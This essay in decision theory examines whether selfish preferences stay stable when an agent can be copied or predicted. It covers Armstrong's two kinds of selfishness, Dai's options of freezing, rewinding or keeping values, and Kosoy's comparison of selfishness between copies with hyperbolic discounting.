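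This assumes that a selfish person is indifferent to worlds without her. Lackofcheese noted that we can set the value of those worlds to zero only because buying a ticket doesn't affect whether she exists. If it did, she would have to decide how good or bad it would be never to have existed.

In the 2017 version of his paper, Armstrong concluded that "selfish" can mean two things. He called the possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and compared how Beauty might value each outcome if everyone who exists buys a ticket.

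| World | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A physically selfish Beauty cares about one particular body. She distinguishes between a world where she exists without a copy and one where she doesn't exist but someone identical does. A psychologically selfish Beauty doesn't care about Snow White when both exist, but if only one of them exists, she values that one, whoever it is. We can imagine her happily using a teleporter that destroys her body and builds a perfect copy elsewhere, and a physically selfish Beauty refusing to.

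The whole dispute is about whether the zero in the second row is correct. Beluga's argument assumes it is, while Armstrong's original answer requires −x instead. The everyday idea of selfishness doesn't settle which value is right, because people have never had to compare their own existence with that of an exact replacement.

Psychologically selfish women may not keep to the price limit of 1/2 if each learns her name before deciding. Suppose the ticket costs 60p. Snow White's own purchase gives her a 1/4 chance of losing 60p and a 1/2 chance of gaining 40p, which is worth 5p on average. But Beauty's purchase costs Snow White 15p on average, because Snow White cares about Beauty's money if only Beauty exists. Each woman therefore does better by buying, whether or not the other does, but if both buy, each is on average 10p worse off than if neither had, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma.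 They will keep to the limit of 1/2 only if they still treat their decisions as linked after learning their names. Physically selfish women don't have this problem, because neither cares what the other buys.

Armstrong also describes psychological selfishness as a midpoint between two other attitudes. In the first, a woman adds up both women's winnings. In the second, she regards her copy on tails as an enemy, so one woman's gain cancels the other's. On tails these attitudes give 2(1 − x) and 0, which average 1 − x.

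Armstrong thinks we should start with what an agent cares about and infer a useful idea of identity from that, rather than start with a theory of personal identity and derive selfish preferences from it, as some philosophers do. There are still limits on what the agent can care about. An agent that didn't value even its closest future self couldn't carry out a decision, and Armstrong doubts that we could call it an agent. One objection to Beluga's answer is that physically selfish people would bet at extreme odds that the universe is very large, as the presumptuous philosopher does, though Beluga didn't think this a strong objection.

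### Freeze, rewind or keep

Armstrong suspects that selfishness is "not a stable concept", because agents who can change what they mean by it will have reasons to do so. *Where do selfish values come from?* describes three ways someone might respond if she discovers this about herself.

She could freeze her current values. Dai thought a narrowing AI system would do this, because it would judge its way of deciding by its current values, and a fixed copy of them would serve them best. But the result depends heavily on when she freezes them. One of the eight people in the example would care about four people for the rest of her life if she froze her values after seeing the walls, but only two if she waited until she had seen the floor. Ann and Bob had the same problem with the priors they happened to have when they stopped updating.

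Dai pointed out that people judge their way of deciding partly by standards other than its own, using something mysterious that he called "normativity" or "philosophy". This might convince them that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and they could then go back to the values they had before. If they go back to the values they had before their first observation, they are no longer selfish.

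Whether rewinding corrects an error depends on what selfishness is. One of Dai's readers wondered whether people really have selfish values, or whether they care about everyone but implicitly believe that other people's experiences are less real than their own. The reader imagined a machine that wants as many staples as possible but can't stop believing that making paperclips is the way to get them, and so behaves exactly like a machine that wants paperclips. If human selfishness is like this, rewinding removes a false belief; otherwise it replaces what a person wants with something she doesn't want. The reader suspected that neuroscientists couldn't tell which description is right without making a moral judgement.

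I think rewinding needs a moral argument that reflection on decision theory doesn't provide. Selfish people have no selfish reason to go back to caring about everyone. They may once have cared about everyone, but that gives them no more reason to do so again than a forty-year-old has to return to the ambitions she had at six.

The remaining option is to keep both the selfish values and the inconsistent way of deciding. Dai suggested that someone might defend this by saying that she values a way of deciding that isn't too alien. She would do worse by it whenever she was copied or met a predictor, but for most people that never happens. Dai concluded only that selfishness may raise as many hard philosophical questions as altruism.

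Yudkowsky was more confident about what an agent would do if it knew in advance that it would be copied. When he presented the bet about green rooms, he claimed that an agent that cares about its own future but not about its duplicates will tend to change itself so that its future copies care about each other. Its reason is selfish, since it expects its future selves to be better off on average. In the example with the two beds, the change raises its expectation from 0.5 units to 1.

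An agent that valued its copies' selfishness as an end in itself could refuse the change, but only if it valued that selfishness at more than half a unit. A better objection is that the copies might not need to care about each other. If they can make binding agreements and transfer units of pleasure, the chooser can give the other copy two units and get one and a half back. Both copies then do better than if the chooser had kept one unit, and both are as selfish as before.

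Like any argument for binding oneself in advance, Yudkowsky's gives an agent no reason to care about duplicates that already exist.

### Is it a mistake to stay selfish?

In the discussion under *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Kosoy argued that it is irrational not to commit yourself in advance to caring about your copies, because making that commitment always makes sense. Her own theory allows agents that care only about their own observations, but when several copies of such an agent exist, they all value each other equally.

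She compared selfishness between copies to hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people value rewards less the longer they have to wait, with a particularly steep drop at the start. An example on LessWrong is someone who keeps pressing the snooze button on an alarm. Suppose a person divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of weeks until it arrives. The person prefers $100 today, worth 100, to $150 in a week, worth 75. If both rewards are a year further off, their values are about 1.9 and 2.8, so the person prefers to wait for the $150, but will switch to the $100 when the year is up.

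According to Kosoy, both cases are disagreements between copies of you, separated by time for the discounter and by place for the duplicates. People may be like this, but she thinks rational agents should be able to settle such disagreements by negotiating until they act as one coherent agent.

The comparison works well for the agent before the copying, who can see both sides and would like to bind them, but less well for the copy who chooses. A person who presses the snooze button can come to regret it because she is the one who arrives late for work. The copy who keeps one unit never becomes the copy who missed out on two, so she has no regrets and nothing to gain from negotiating unless the other copy can offer her something.

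Kosoy acknowledged a more serious difficulty in applying her theory to people. One way to fit human values to the theory's mathematics would be to say that when there are several copies of you, only the best-off ones matter. The chooser should then give, since one copy would have two units instead of one. But you would also have no reason to relieve a copy's suffering as long as another copy was happier. Kosoy said she didn't like this solution at all.

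Another participant in that discussion asked whether goals that don't mention "me" are any more stable if the agent updates. They aren't, since an agent that updates will refuse to pay the mugger even if all it wants is paperclips. So instability isn't unique to selfish goals, and someone who is content to update can't easily object to selfishness for being unstable.

The paperclip agent can stop updating and still want exactly what it wanted before. But if the selfish chooser stopped updating, including on which bed she had woken up in, she would keep giving each bed a weight of 1/2 and would give the other copy two units. She would then be acting for the people she might have been, and few of us would call that selfish. To be selfish, she has to take account of where she is, because until she does, her goal isn't about anyone in particular.

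A person who never had the chance to commit herself in advance has a stronger defence. Suppose a predictor has put two boxes in front of you. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. Taking the left-hand one is free, but the predictor put a bomb in it if it expected you to take the right-hand one. It made its prediction by simulating you seeing a bomb on the left. You now see a bomb on the left, and you can't tell whether you are the simulation.

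If you are the simulation, you will stop existing as soon as you choose, so, being selfish, you don't care which box you take. If you are real, the left-hand box will kill you. You should therefore take the right-hand box. The causal reasoner in Newcomb's problem, who thought she might be a simulation, took one box only because she cared about the real person's money. You don't care about anyone else's money.

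Before opening your eyes, you would have wanted to commit to taking the left-hand box, because the simulation would then have taken it too and the predictor would not have put the bomb in it. But you made no such commitment. Given that and what you care about, it is hard to find a mistake in taking the right-hand box, unless someone can show that something is wrong with caring in this way. Kosoy's argument shows only that you missed an earlier chance to commit, if you had one.

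You could still adopt UDT at this point, with a utility function that counts only those instances of you who have seen a bomb without having made a commitment. You would take the right-hand box and be consistent from then on. But you would no longer be selfish in the same way, because you would care about every instance of you in that situation, including ones you will never meet. You might reasonably want to think for a long time before accepting such a strange goal. Even if you accepted it, you probably couldn't keep it without some technology for rewriting your own mind.
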